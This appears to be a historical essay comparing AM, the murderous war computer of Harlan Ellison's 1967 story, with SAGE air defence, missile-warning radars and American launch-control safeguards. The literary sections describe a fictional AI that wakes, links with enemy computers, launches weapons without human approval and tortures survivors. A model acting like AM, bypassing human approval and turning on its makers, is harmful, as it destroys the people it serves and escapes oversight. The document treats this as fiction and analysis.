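# Cold War Automated Command and Control and AM, the War Computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 Story

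## The 1967 story and what it says about AM's origins

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" is a short story by the American writer Harlan Ellison about a war computer that has killed almost the whole human race. The science fiction magazine IF (1967) printed it in its March issue, and it won the Hugo Award for best short story the following year. The computer, AM, grew out of machines that the Americans, the Russians and the Chinese built to manage a third world war. It has kept five people alive underground for 109 years to torture them. Ted, one of the five, narrates the story.

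Ellison published the story during the Cold War, when the three countries that build AM, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons, China only since 1964. The US Air Force had been running SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computer network for air defence, since 1958. SAGE was part of military command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders to forces. AM also starts out as command and control equipment, but Ellison wrote very little about its beginnings, which limits how far the two can be compared.

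### Gorrister's account

Nearly all of the story's account of AM's origins comes in one conversation. AM has just blinded Benny, once a brilliant theorist, for trying to climb out. The others sit round a small fire telling stories to stop him crying, and Benny asks what AM means. Gorrister, who was a conscientious objector and a peace marcher before AM took him, gives an answer he has given a thousand times. When Gorrister starts in the wrong place, Benny beats on the floor with his fist until he goes back to the beginning.

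Gorrister says the Cold War started and "became World War Three and just kept going." He doesn't say when, why or how the fighting began. People start the war without a computer's involvement, because at this point in his account nobody has built AM. LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream Summary*, a study guide, reverses this order by giving each of the three countries an AM during the Cold War and having the machines link up as the conflict grows into a world war. The order matters for any comparison with real systems, which governments built in peacetime and largely in the hope of preventing a war.

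Gorrister says the war was big and very complex, "so they needed the computers to handle it." Complexity is the only reason he gives, and he does not mention speed or missiles that arrive before a general has had time to think. His war must have been rather slow, since three countries had time to sink shafts and keep building until the works had "honeycombed the entire planet." A few hours of all-out missile exchange would not have allowed that, so for a good part of its length Ellison's World War Three cannot have been the quick mutual destruction that the phrase now calls up.

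Gorrister never says who "they" are. He says they kept adding "this element and that element", and everything was fine until the additions had spread through the whole Earth. Nobody in his account sets out to make a mind. Ted also says later that people gave AM sentience inadvertently.

Gorrister then says in a single sentence that AM "woke up and knew who he was", linked himself, and began "feeding all the killing data" until everyone was dead but the five. The last quoted phrase is the vaguest and the most important. The natural reading is that the computers held the information needed to aim and fire the weapons of the war, and that AM now used it against everybody at once. But Gorrister does not say what AM fed the data into, and he mentions no missile, bomb or launch order. That AM launched nuclear weapons is therefore an inference, though a good one. Ted speaks of the "blasted skin"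 of a world that was once home to billions, which fits a nuclear war. Benny has radiation scars, but AM gave him those afterwards, as a torment.

The story doesn't reveal AM's motive until the machine enters Ted's mind. Ted comes out of that ordeal believing that people had allowed AM to think but given him nothing to do with the ability, and that AM, unable to wander or belong anywhere, killed them in his rage. So AM acted knowingly and deliberately, not because he broke down or mistook a flock of birds for a bomber fleet. EBSCO's *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, a reference entry on the collection named after the story, describes AM as "programmed to wage war", which is a little stronger than Gorrister's "handle" and leaves out that nobody programmed the hatred.

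The account of AM's origins also comes from two questionable sources. Gorrister tries to shorten it every time he tells it, and AM has altered his mind, leaving him indifferent to most things. Ted, who relays the account, insists that he is the only sane one of the five and that the others are plotting against him, and Ellison clearly means the reader to doubt him. The story includes no other witness to AM's origins. A reader can accept the account as the story's premise but should probably not rely on its details.

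### The letters, and which machine woke first

Gorrister's first, misplaced answer explained the name and gave a second, slightly different history. At first the letters meant Allied Mastercomputer. Then they meant Adaptive Manipulator, which suggests a machine that had begun to adjust its own workings. After it developed sentience and linked itself up, "they called it an Aggressive Menace", but by then it was too late. Finally the machine took the letters as a word and called itself AM, as in "I am". Gorrister explains this with René Descartes's Latin phrase *cogito ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am".

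So somebody was still alive to call the machine a menace after it had woken and joined itself together. That implies an interval, of unknown length, in which people knew what had happened and could not stop it. The shorter account by the fire goes straight from waking to killing, with no such interval. Gorrister does not explain the word "Allied", or why three enemies gave their machines the same English initials. The initials probably match because the pun on "I am" needs them to. The pun is also religious, since "I am" is the name God gives to Moses from the burning bush, and AM later appears to the five as a burning bush. The critic John B. Ower, in *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), treats this religious meaning as the centre of the story and reads AM as an inversion of the Christian God of love.

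Popular retellings often add a detail that is not in the magazine text, that the American computer woke first and absorbed the Russian and Chinese ones. Gorrister twice lists "the Chinese AM and the Russian AM and the Yankee AM", then says only that one day AM woke up, without giving it a nationality. Careful readers have filled the gap in different ways. In Ower's reading, all three networks become conscious and then amalgamate. The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, an essay on the story and its adaptations, describes one machine growing sentient and later assimilating the world's other major supercomputers, but doesn't name its country. In the LitCharts account, the computers link themselves and, as in Ower's, none of them leads.

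Gorrister's phrase "he linked himself" best fits a single mind that wakes and then reaches out, though it could also describe three machines that wake more or less together. It establishes only that AM is awake before he is linked, and linked before the killing starts. If the American machine had absorbed the other two, the United States would in some grim sense have won. Because the printed text gives AM no nationality, no country wins, and no country's engineers are more to blame than another's.

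### The talkfields

Most book editions have strips of dots between some passages that look like punched paper tape and did not appear in the 1967 magazine version. Ellison called them "talkfields", and they represent AM's speech interrupting Ted's narration. They are written in a real code, the International Telegraph Alphabet No. 2, which engineers devised for teletypewriters, machines that send typed text down a wire. Each character takes one row across the tape, with a hole or no hole in each of five positions. This gives 32 patterns, too few for the letters, numerals and punctuation together, so two of the patterns switch the receiving machine between a set of letters and a set of figures.

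One talkfield spells "I think, therefore I am" and the other spells *Cogito ergo sum*, so AM keeps repeating, in two languages, the thought with which he named himself. Only readers with a code table can tell, and even they would have struggled with many early editions, in which printers garbled, inverted or mirrored the strips. Ellison wrote in the 1991 edition of *The Essential Ellison*, a retrospective collection, that the strips appeared there correctly for the first time.

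The teletype code fits the period, but it doesn't point to a real model for AM. Telegraph offices, newsrooms and armies all used teletype routinely, so a writer could have a machine print messages on paper tape without knowing anything about military computers.

### Where Ellison said the story came from

Ellison talked about the story for decades, and the sources he named are pictures. His friend William Rotsler, a cartoonist, had drawn a rag doll with no mouth, and Rotsler's caption supplied the title and some of the idea. More of the idea came from the artist Dennis Smith's drawing of a black humanoid figure without a mouth, though The Bedlam Files mentions two illustrations by Smith. Frederik Pohl, who edited IF, commissioned the story for an issue devoted to Hugo winners, as Ellison had recently won for "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman". Ellison gave conflicting accounts of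 the writing, claiming at one time that he wrote the story in a single night and at another that it took him a year and a half in various hotel rooms.

Ellison was more consistent about the story's meaning. He objected when people took it as an attack on machines, saying it was "anti-misuse by humans", and elsewhere called it a warning about the misuse of technology. Ted supports this reading at the end of the story, when he describes AM as a thing "whom we created because our time was badly spent". Ower's reading is much the same, that people in the story make their electronic double out of ignorance and evil. In a 2013 interview Ellison also compared AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it, a comparison that concerns cruelty rather than weapons.

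Nothing in these accounts ties AM to a real system. Ellison does not mention SAGE, a missile-warning radar, a strategist's book or a particular accident. The hardware in the story is just as generic. The five walk among memory banks, "crackle-finish" cabinets and dials with glass faces, which could be found in any computer room of the period. AM boasts of 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and measures his hatred in nanoangstroms, a unit more than ten thousand times smaller than a proton. Ellison chose these numbers for their sound. He wrote on a manual typewriter and still owned no computer in the mid-1990s.

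Ellison's silence does not prove that he knew nothing of military computers. He read newspapers, and he had the Cold War and its three main nuclear rivals in mind, because he put them in the story. But a likeness between AM and an actual machine does not show that he modelled AM on that machine, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that he based AM on SAGE or any other Air Force system.

### What to compare

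Gorrister's word "handle" covers several jobs that real armed forces keep apart, and they have their own names for them.

Early warning means detecting an attack by radar or satellite before the weapons arrive. It gives bombers time to take off or a leader time to decide. AM's builders may have had early warning, but it plays no part in the story's account, where the war is already under way.

In deterrence by retaliation, a country threatens to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own (a second strike), hoping that its enemy will then never attack first. The threat works only if the enemy believes that enough weapons would survive and that somebody could still order their use, which is why the nuclear powers have worried about telephone lines and bunkers as well as warheads. AM deters no one, because his builders are already at war when they sink the first shaft, and whatever threats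 they had made to one another beforehand had not kept the peace.

When there is a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete an action unless a person approves it. A computer might find the target and work out the missile's course, but the missile would not launch until an officer turned a key. This is stricter than having someone watch the machine and interrupt it if necessary, because then the action goes ahead if the watcher is slow or asleep. At the end of Gorrister's account, no person approves anything. He does not say whether AM got around a safeguard or its builders never installed one, which would be a very different failure.

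AM's hatred has no counterpart in a radar station or a launch centre, but three of his other features can be compared with real Cold War systems. First, his builders let him run the whole war, whereas a real commander of the time might have given a computer one task, such as tracking aircraft. Second, he can launch weapons without asking anyone, if that is what feeding the killing data means. Third, he joins with his rivals, which puts three arsenals under one will. D. F. Jones had already brought an American and a Soviet defence computer together in his novel *Colossus*, published the year before Ellison's story. This third feature is the hardest to picture in practice because it needs some line of communication between enemies at war, and Gorrister doesn't explain who set one up.

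## SAGE, the computer network built to stop Soviet bombers, 1949–1963

SAGE had a much narrower job than AM. The US Air Force built it to find Soviet bombers approaching North America and to guide fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards them. It played no part in aiming weapons at the Soviet Union. It is still the natural comparison for the story, because no armed force had previously given networked computers such a large role in managing a battle.

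### The problem of 1949

Before August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the United States had hardly any air defence, and the Air Force did not much want one. According to Rozee's undergraduate history thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015), American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb for another four years. Most Air Force generals were former pilots who believed in attack and meant to destroy enemy bombers on the ground. In 1946 the radar engineer Louis Ridenour had given another reason to doubt air defence, pointing out that a system able to shoot down nine bombers in ten could still lose whole cities to the tenth.

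The Soviet bomb immediately changed the politics of air defense. The Air Force recruited volunteers to watch the sky through binoculars and telephone the nearest air base when they saw a bomber. At its peak, this Ground Observer Corps had 305,000 people at 8,000 posts. They mostly reported airliners and birds, and commanders ignored their reports. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*, a public talk with two SAGE veterans (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), the historian Paul Edwards said that the real purpose of the corps was to show the public that somebody was doing something.

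Radar was the serious tool, and the British had the best system for using it. During the Second World War, British radar stations telephoned their reports to a control room, where staff plotted them on a map and directed fighters from it. The map could be five minutes out of date. In that time a bomber flying at 225 miles an hour moved about 19 miles, and a jet bomber at 600 miles an hour moved 50. A controller could estimate a bomber's current position from its last known course, but any turn in the meantime made the estimate wrong, and the error was more than twice as large at jet speed.

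Low-flying bombers were even harder to detect. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides an aircraft close to the ground until it is near the station. A bomber's crew could also detect the radar's pulses before the station could detect the much weaker echo, so they knew when to dive. Flying low burns more fuel, but a bomber would need to do it for only about a tenth of the trip. Detecting low-flying bombers required many radars, close enough together for their coverage to overlap. Two or three stations would then report the same aircraft in slightly different places, and people with telephones and a plotting board could not match up the reports for every aircraft in time.

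By late 1950 the government had approved 75 permanent radar stations, all feeding manual control rooms. The Air Force historian McMullen records in *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958* that some critics thought this network would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking force. The wide range probably reflects how little anybody knew about how well the network would work.

### Whirlwind finds a use

In November 1949 a colleague told George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that US air defence radars were in disarray. Valley proposed a study, and the next month the Air Force put him in charge of it. His group, usually known as the Valley Committee, recommended sending radar data automatically to a central computer, which would track aircraft and help control the weapons.

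Hardly any computer of 1949 could have done this, because nearly all of them were designed as calculators. A scientist brought a problem and came back later for the answer. The exception was Whirlwind, also at MIT. The project had begun in 1944 as the controller for a Navy flight simulator, which had to respond as the pilot moved the stick. Its leader, Jay Forrester, therefore wanted a machine that worked in real time, keeping up with events as they happened. He spent about five million dollars on it, when a typical computer project cost between $100,000 and $500,000. By 1949 the Navy was losing patience, and there was a proposal to cut his budget to about a tenth. Forrester had meanwhile drawn up a 15-year, two-billion-dollar plan for military computers, so he had his arguments ready when Valley came looking.

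In September 1950 the MIT group sent digitised data from a radar at Hanscom Field, an airfield outside Boston, to Whirlwind in Cambridge over ordinary commercial telephone lines. In April 1951 they used the same radar and computer for the first live demonstration of an automatic interception. Both dates come from *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of the project's engineers. MIT then set up the Lincoln Laboratory to develop the idea, and by September 1953 the laboratory had a small working version, the Cape Cod System, which later tracked 48 aircraft.

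Winning over the Air Force took longer. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence which stopped 25 per cent of attackers was highly capable, and that spending huge sums to reach that level would take money from the bombers. He recalled that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. General Benjamin Chidlaw, head of the Air Defense Command, thought MIT's scheme was too far in the future and preferred one from the University of Michigan, which improved the existing British-style equipment, but MIT won. Valley later said that anyone who thought SAGE had succeeded on its excellence alone was "a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge", and Rozee finds that its backers relied on salesmanship, bullying and inside connections. McMullen thinks the Soviet test of a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 ended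 the opposition to automated air defence within the Eisenhower administration.

IBM got the production contract in February 1954, and the system was named SAGE that July. Its prototype computer was installed at the Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1955. The first operational centre opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey in the summer of 1958, though sources differ on whether the date was 26 June or 1 July.

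### One bomber, step by step

SAGE divided the country into sectors. Each had a direction center, a windowless four-storey concrete building with a computer on the second floor and the operators on the fourth. IBM made the computer, which the military designated AN/FSQ-7. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each building, most of them at consoles wired directly to the computer.

The table follows one hostile aircraft through this arrangement. It draws on *Sage*, a 1957 technical paper by three of the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, and on an Air Force publicity film that Earnest and colleagues showed at their talk.

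| Step | Machine or human | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Machine | Long-range radars picked up the aircraft, and smaller "gap-filler" radars covered the space between them. Other radars measured its height. |
| Transmission | Machine | Equipment at the radar site turned the aircraft's position into digits and sent them down a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second. |
| Tracking | Machine, with human monitors | The computer put reports from all the radars on one map and joined them into a track with a position and a speed. Operators watched the tracks on their screens. |
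| Identification | Human, with machine help | The computer held the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft. An operator decided that this track was not one of them and was hostile. |
| Choice of weapon | Human, with machine help | The computer worked out which defences were within range. A senior officer gave the track to a weapons director, who decided what to send. |
| Launch | Human | An intercept director took over the target and gave the order through his console. |
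| Guidance | Machine, with a human supervisor | The computer calculated a course to the meeting point, corrected it as the bomber moved, and sent it by radio to the fighter or missile. |
| Attack | Pilot, or the missile's own radar | The pilot fired rockets. A missile found the bomber with its radar and dived on it. |
| Return | Machine | The computer guided the fighters back to base. |

The operator selected an aircraft by pointing a light gun, a pistol-shaped device, at its spot on the screen. He could then request information about the aircraft or give it an identification number, as a console in the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* illustrates. He gave most other instructions by pressing buttons.

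The role of human operators is the most important point of comparison between SAGE and AM. Everett and colleagues wrote that people recognised certain patterns faster than any computer of the day, and that operators were needed above all for tactical judgements, such as identifying an aircraft or committing a weapon to attack it. When an audience member at the 1998 talk asked whether the system could launch without human intervention, the engineer Les Earnest said no. It always took two people, a weapons director to designate the target and an intercept director to launch. Edwards added that the designers had contemplated launching automatically, but he did not say which designers, or when.

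SAGE kept a human in the loop, but he relied on what the computer displayed. It generated about 200 different displays every two and a half seconds, selected some of them for each operator, and could force an urgent one onto his screen. A small extra display could show him why the computer had rejected one of his actions. None of this meant that the computer made the decisions, and no unaided person could have followed the battle with thousands of pieces of data arriving every second. Still, an officer who judged a track to be hostile was judging a spot that the computer had assembled from radar echoes, and the bomber might be hundreds of miles away.

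The computer responded within several seconds to requests for guidance and displays, although new data could still take several minutes to pass through the whole system. It eliminated five minutes of telephoning from the steps where that delay was most harmful.

### The missile on the noisy line

Guidance became more automatic over time. At first, a controller read the computer's course to the pilot by voice radio. Then a data link showed the same instructions on a cockpit display, and in some later fighters it fed them to the autopilot, which steered the aircraft to the interception.

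The Bomarc missile rose vertically on a rocket, switched to a jet engine, and cruised at high altitude under the computer's direction until its own radar took over for the dive near the bomber. In August 1958 a SAGE computer in New York State guided a Bomarc launched from Cape Canaveral in Florida to a successful interception. Since some Bomarcs were to carry nuclear warheads, the Air Force wanted proof that nobody could launch one by accident. Earnest led the team that had to show that no combination of faults was at all likely to fire a missile, and that it would take at least two "berserk people" to do it deliberately.

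Earnest told his audience that engineers who reviewed the launch equipment had found two faults. The launch site had a test setting that let technicians send the missiles simulated firing commands. If they then switched back to the operating setting without resetting each missile, all the missiles would stand up and fire. Boeing, which made the Bomarc, quickly corrected this fault.

The other, subtler fault involved the two telephone lines that ran from the computer to each launch site. A box at the site switched to the spare line when the main one failed. If the spare was dead too, the box amplified the noise on it and produced a stream of random digits. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that this stream would produce a firing command by chance in a little over two minutes. To launch, however, the missile also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, and noise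 was very unlikely to supply all three. The missile would probably rise to its firing position but not launch. Earnest published the analysis as "Inadvertent Erection of the IM-99A", using the missile's official designation. He said that two weeks later a missile did rise this way at a site in suburban Washington.

His team fixed the problem by making the box shut down when it detected a dead spare line. This made the equipment fail-safe, meaning that a breakdown leads to a safe outcome. Earnest was telling a 40-year-old story to a laughing audience, and he may have exaggerated it. If it is roughly right, a system that required two officers to approve every launch briefly contained a part that could begin one with no officer's approval and no enemy present, because the designers had not considered a failure of the line.

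### Two computers in each building, and a line to the next

Computers with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes broke down often, but air defence had to run around the clock. Each direction center therefore had two identical AN/FSQ-7s on opposite sides of the same floor. One ran the air battle while the other stood by, and they shared the latest data so that the standby could take over. Edwards put the total downtime at between one and ten hours a year, when most computers of the period were down for weeks. The second machine was only a spare, and the two did not have to produce matching results.

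The centres were also joined to one another, which seems to be the closest any real system of the time came to AM's linked machines. When an aircraft flew out of one sector, the computer there automatically sent its track to the computer next door, which kept following it without any operator having to telephone. Everett and colleagues described neighbouring centres as "continuously warning, informing, and acknowledging". The computers also sent tracks to a few combat centres, which each supervised several sectors.

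The link between SAGE's computers was modest. They sent each other positions, warnings and the status of weapons over leased telephone circuits, in formats the designers had fixed beforehand. These messages could not change the program on the receiving computer. Programmers at a central office wrote that program and sent out new versions on magnetic tape, typically many months apart. Programmers at a site could make emergency repairs, but only the central office could change the master copy. Every computer on the network belonged to the same side. Unlike AM, which joins with the enemy's computers, SAGE had neither a line nor a common format for doing so.

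### Size, cost and length of the program

An AN/FSQ-7 weighed about 250 tons and filled the floor of a large building. It contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, used about a million watts, and carried out some 75,000 instructions a second. IBM built 56 of the computers for about half a billion dollars, or roughly nine million each.

Estimates of the whole system's cost vary. Edwards gave a range of $4 billion to $12 billion at about 1960 prices, and Rozee gives $10 billion. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar's 2019 Harvard dissertation on American air defence, gives $11 billion. The estimates probably differ partly because they include different things, since SAGE depended on radars and telephone lines that had to be paid for anyway. Even the lowest is about twice the wartime cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In December 1955 the Air Force had expected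 to get 46 direction centers for $1.161 billion. By 1962, with fewer than half of them built, it was spending about $2 billion a year.

Sources also disagree about the length of the program. Everett and colleagues counted 75,000 instructions in 1957. Edwards gave about a quarter of a million lines for the first operational version a year later, and Rozee gives close to half a million. The smallest number covers the air-defence program itself. The larger ones presumably add the software for testing, simulation and maintenance, which can easily be longer than the main program in a project of this kind. By some estimates, the 800 programmers at the peak of the effort were about a fifth of all the programmers in the world.

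Almost none of SAGE was underground, unlike AM, whose shafts Gorrister describes in Ellison's story. Earnest said that MIT had recommended burying the computers from the beginning and that the Pentagon refused because of the expense. The concrete buildings could withstand only a modest blast. The Air Force also put many of them on the bases of the Strategic Air Command, its nuclear bomber force, which Earnest claimed was because those bases had the best officers' clubs. A Soviet attack on the bombers would then have destroyed the air defence as well.

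In 1958 the Air Force began to plan an underground version of SAGE. Its Super Combat Centers would sit hundreds of feet down, where a missile's blast would do less harm, and use a smaller AN/FSQ-7 with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. To pay for them, the Air Force cancelled less important direction centers. Late in 1959 it suspended the Super Combat Centers too, and by then workmen had started digging at only one site, North Bay in Ontario. According to Volmar, that bunker opened in 1963 with the old vacuum-tube computers and worked as an ordinary direction center. In Ellison's story AM's builders honeycombed the planet, but the real programme produced only this one underground center.

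Missiles had made SAGE outdated by then. Its radars and interceptors were no use against warheads falling from space, and other systems handled missile warning. The Soviet Union had never built the large bomber fleet that SAGE was designed to stop. The Air Force finished 22 centres (some counts give 23 or 24), but it had closed five of them, each after four years or less, before the Ontario centre opened. Another four closed in 1966 and 1967, the year Ellison's story appeared. By 1966 Hollywood prop houses were renting out panels from scrapped AN/FSQ-7s for film and television sets. The last six centres stayed in service until 1983.

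### What the Sky Shield exercises could show

SAGE never faced a Soviet bomber attack, so most evidence of how well it would have worked comes from exercises. The largest were the three Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962, in which Strategic Air Command crews flew mock attacks on North America and the air defences tried to intercept them. By one account, only about a quarter of the attackers would have been intercepted.

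Whether that was a failure depends on what people had expected. A quarter is the same figure that Vandenberg had called highly capable in 1953. It also falls within the 5 to 30 per cent that critics had predicted for the manual system, before the government spent anything on SAGE. But it is far below the 60 to 70 per cent that a group of scientists at the Lincoln Laboratory's 1952 summer study had hoped a concentrated effort could reach. In a nuclear war, the three-quarters that got through would have been enough to destroy the country's main cities.

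Several features of the exercises suggest that the real defence would have stopped fewer than a quarter of the attackers. A mock interception tested whether the radars, the computer and the controller could bring a fighter to the right place, but not whether its weapon would work. The authorities also grounded civil flights during the exercises, which made it easier to tell friend from enemy than on an ordinary day. Most importantly, no exercise included a missile strike on the direction centers an hour before the bombers arrived. However, the attackers were American crews who knew a great deal about the system, and Soviet crews might have done less well.

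Jamming was the biggest uncertainty. An attacker can jam a radar with radio noise or drop clouds of metal strips that return false echoes, and Earnest said that SAGE could not track bombers that did both. In his first week at the Lincoln Laboratory, he asked a radar specialist what they would do if the enemy jammed them, and the man said, "Well, we shut down." Edwards says that staff fudged many of the tests to make the system look better, which, if true, makes even the good results weak evidence.

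### A weapon or a dream?

The best-known explanation of why the United States kept paying for SAGE is from Edwards (1996). *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of his book *The Closed World*, uses the term "closed-world discourse" for the language, technologies and practices that supported "visions of centrally controlled, automated global power" in American Cold War politics. Edwards argues that computers helped sustain these visions by letting the armed forces build real control systems on a gigantic scale, and by encouraging people to think of world politics as a kind of system that the right technology could manage.

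Paul Edwards, who uses SAGE as one of his main examples, begins with the scientists and engineers who pressed for the system against the resistance of many senior officers. The Air Force planned to strike first if it saw an attack coming, which left little for a defence to do. That strategy, along with the problems with jamming, testing and exposed buildings, makes it hard to explain the spending by the protection SAGE provided. Edwards concludes that SAGE succeeded in other ways, because it paid for a computer industry and made people feel that somebody was defending them. On the Computer History Museum's speaker page for his 1998 talk, *Paul Edwards*, he calls SAGE "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense".

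Edwards also claimed that many, perhaps most, of the people on the project knew that its military potential was minimal. Earnest held that view. He told the 1998 audience that nobody had ever specified how many bombers the system should be able to stop, and he called it "a gigantic boondoggle". James Wong, who sat on the same panel and had led programming teams at several stages of the project, remembered it differently. He said his colleagues wanted to protect the country, do something nobody had done before and prove the sceptics wrong, and had no time to think about whether the system would soon be obsolete. In Jacobs's memoir, defence officials generally believed in the bomber threat and were willing to pay whatever it cost to meet it. Three engineers are too few to settle the question, but their accounts do not support "most".

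The engineers also do not sound much like people dreaming of total control. F. W. Loomis, who directed MIT's first full study in 1951, warned the Air Force that he knew of no new invention that would solve the problem simply. In his foreword to Jacobs's book, Everett remembers that a small group with no legal authority over the other organisations tried to reach agreement in "thousand-man meetings" because nobody else wanted to be responsible for the whole system. There may have been a more ambitious faction. In 1953 *Fortune* magazine described a circle of atomic scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted an air defence so strong that the country would not need an atomic offensive. McMullen repeats the story but notes that he found no confirmation elsewhere.

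Edwards replies that a vision can have influence even if the engineers did not hold it. It was plainly in the publicity. In the Air Force film, the bombers approach, the fighters meet them, the enemy is destroyed, and the only remaining task is to guide everybody home. The strongest evidence for his view comes from Earnest, who offered it as a complaint. The display room, with its blue consoles and dim light, became a showpiece for generals and congressmen, and once they had seen it, everyone decided that "this is the way to run a war". The Air Force then ordered a series of other computerised command systems, most of which, in Earnest's opinion, did not work. Edwards's thesis seems to hold up well as an account of how SAGE affected its visitors, but less well as an account of why people built it.

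Volmar thinks that Edwards made factual mistakes and had only a vague idea of how a SAGE sector operated, but that Edwards's general criticism stands. He is equally doubtful of the engineers' histories, some of them commissioned by the MITRE Corporation, which was formed to carry on the SAGE work. These histories tend to judge the project by computers and careers that nobody could have predicted when it began. Volmar's own explanation is that a large organisation has no single set of aims. Problems and solutions move through it separately and sometimes meet, as Valley's radar problem met Forrester's unwanted computer.

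Volmar extends the argument beyond SAGE. In the late 1950s the Air Force started nearly two dozen command and control systems, most of them descended from SAGE in some way. In Ellison's story, Gorrister describes war planners who also kept adding elements, until the whole machine woke up as one mind. The systems in Volmar's history stayed separate. Each made sense to the office that ran it, but together they never formed a defence against nuclear war.

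## Missile warning and the authority to launch in the United States, 1957–1967

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. American planners had been counting on two or three hours' notice of a bomber attack. The Air Force now estimated that a missile would hit 33 to 46 minutes after launch, and nothing in service could shoot one down.

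Missiles changed the purpose of early warning. Radar had guided fighters to incoming bombers, but against missiles it could only give American bombers time to take off, leaders time to reach shelter, and the President time to decide whether to fire back. Unlike SAGE, the missile-warning computers sent their information to the people who would have to order an attack on the Soviet Union, and to order it quickly. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a once-secret history written for the Pentagon, reports that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected in the late 1940s to need 45 days to go to war, but had 15 minutes by the beginning of the 1960s.

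### Three radar stations

The Air Force asked for missile-warning radars in June 1955 but dropped the idea because they would cost $1.3 billion. Within weeks of Sputnik it revived the plan as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS. Ray's Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, follows the construction of the system's three stations. Thule in Greenland began operating in October 1960, Clear in Alaska a year later, and Fylingdales in the north of England in September 1963, after 53 strikes by the workforce. Together the stations cost nearly $900 million.

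Thule and Clear used fixed antennas 165 feet high and 400 feet long. Each antenna sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A missile climbing over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. Once its engines have stopped, a ballistic missile follows a fixed arc, so a computer needed only two good fixes to calculate where it would land. The forecast was accurate to within about 300 miles, which was enough to distinguish an attack on the United States from a satellite launch, but not an attack on Washington from one on New York.

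The stations sent their data to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters at Colorado Springs. A display there showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the number of minutes until the next impact, and an alarm level. SAC's headquarters near Omaha and three rooms in the Pentagon had similar displays. The Air Force expected at least 15 minutes' warning, but only of missiles that came over the Pole on the usual path. Missiles could avoid the radars if they were fired from submarines, on a low trajectory, or the long way round the Earth.

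### Moonrise, 5 October 1960

The Thule radar had been operating for less than a week when it detected something in its lower fan, and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest level.

This is one of the most frequently retold false alarms of the Cold War. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. In Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar detects dozens of missiles and NORAD goes to its maximum alert. The official histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues give neither a percentage nor a number of missiles. Both say that NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points, which it should have been able to calculate if missiles had really been on their way. An official historian had some reason to play the incident down, but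 Ray is candid about other faults in the system. The popular versions may also confuse the alarm level on the display with the readiness of the forces, which officers decide separately.

The object took 20 minutes to rise from the lower fan to the upper one, too slow for a missile, since 20 minutes is about half a missile's entire flight. But real missiles would have started to land within that time, so the staff cannot have waited for this clue to decide. In a popular story that gives another reason for doubt, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York. Khrushchev was there, attending the United Nations, and it would have been an unlikely time for a Soviet attack. The two official histories leave the scene out.

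The object was the Moon, rising over the horizon. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, while an echo from the edge of the radar's intended range returns in about three hundredths of a second. Thule had therefore sent many more pulses by the time the lunar echo arrived, and the equipment presumably timed the echo from a recent pulse, which made the Moon look like an object a few thousand miles away. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric disturbances, but apparently nobody had considered the Moon.

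Engineers stopped the lunar echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles driving near the antennas and the station's own test equipment then caused false alarms. Later, satellites and their debris set off alarms in both radar fans at Thule and Clear. A modification in July 1961 dealt with the satellite alarms.

Three weeks before the moonrise, a group of Air Force and civilian consultants known as the Winter Study Group had finished an eight-month review of the Air Force's command systems. The group advised against any strategy that relied entirely on reacting quickly to warning, because it thought there was too great a chance of getting no warning, or of "'retaliating' on a false alarm". It preferred a command system that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to make a snap judgement.

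### Bombers that turned back by themselves

Because time was short, SAC kept part of its bomber force armed and fuelled, with crews standing by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. President Kennedy raised the share on this ground alert from a third to a half in 1961. As many as 200 aircraft could take off in the busiest minute of a full launch.

Bombers, unlike missiles, could be launched on a doubtful warning and recalled, provided that their crews received the order to return. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wrote in October 1957 that it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the force by long-range radio after it had taken off. Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably exaggerating to get better radios, but radio interference could still start a war if bombers continued to their targets unless ordered back.

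Under positive control, the procedure SAC adopted, bombers flew to a point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they received the "go" code, an authenticated order to proceed. They needed no recall order, so they would return even if they had taken off by mistake, missed a message or had a broken radio. SAC at first called the procedure "Fail Safe", which became the title of a 1962 novel.

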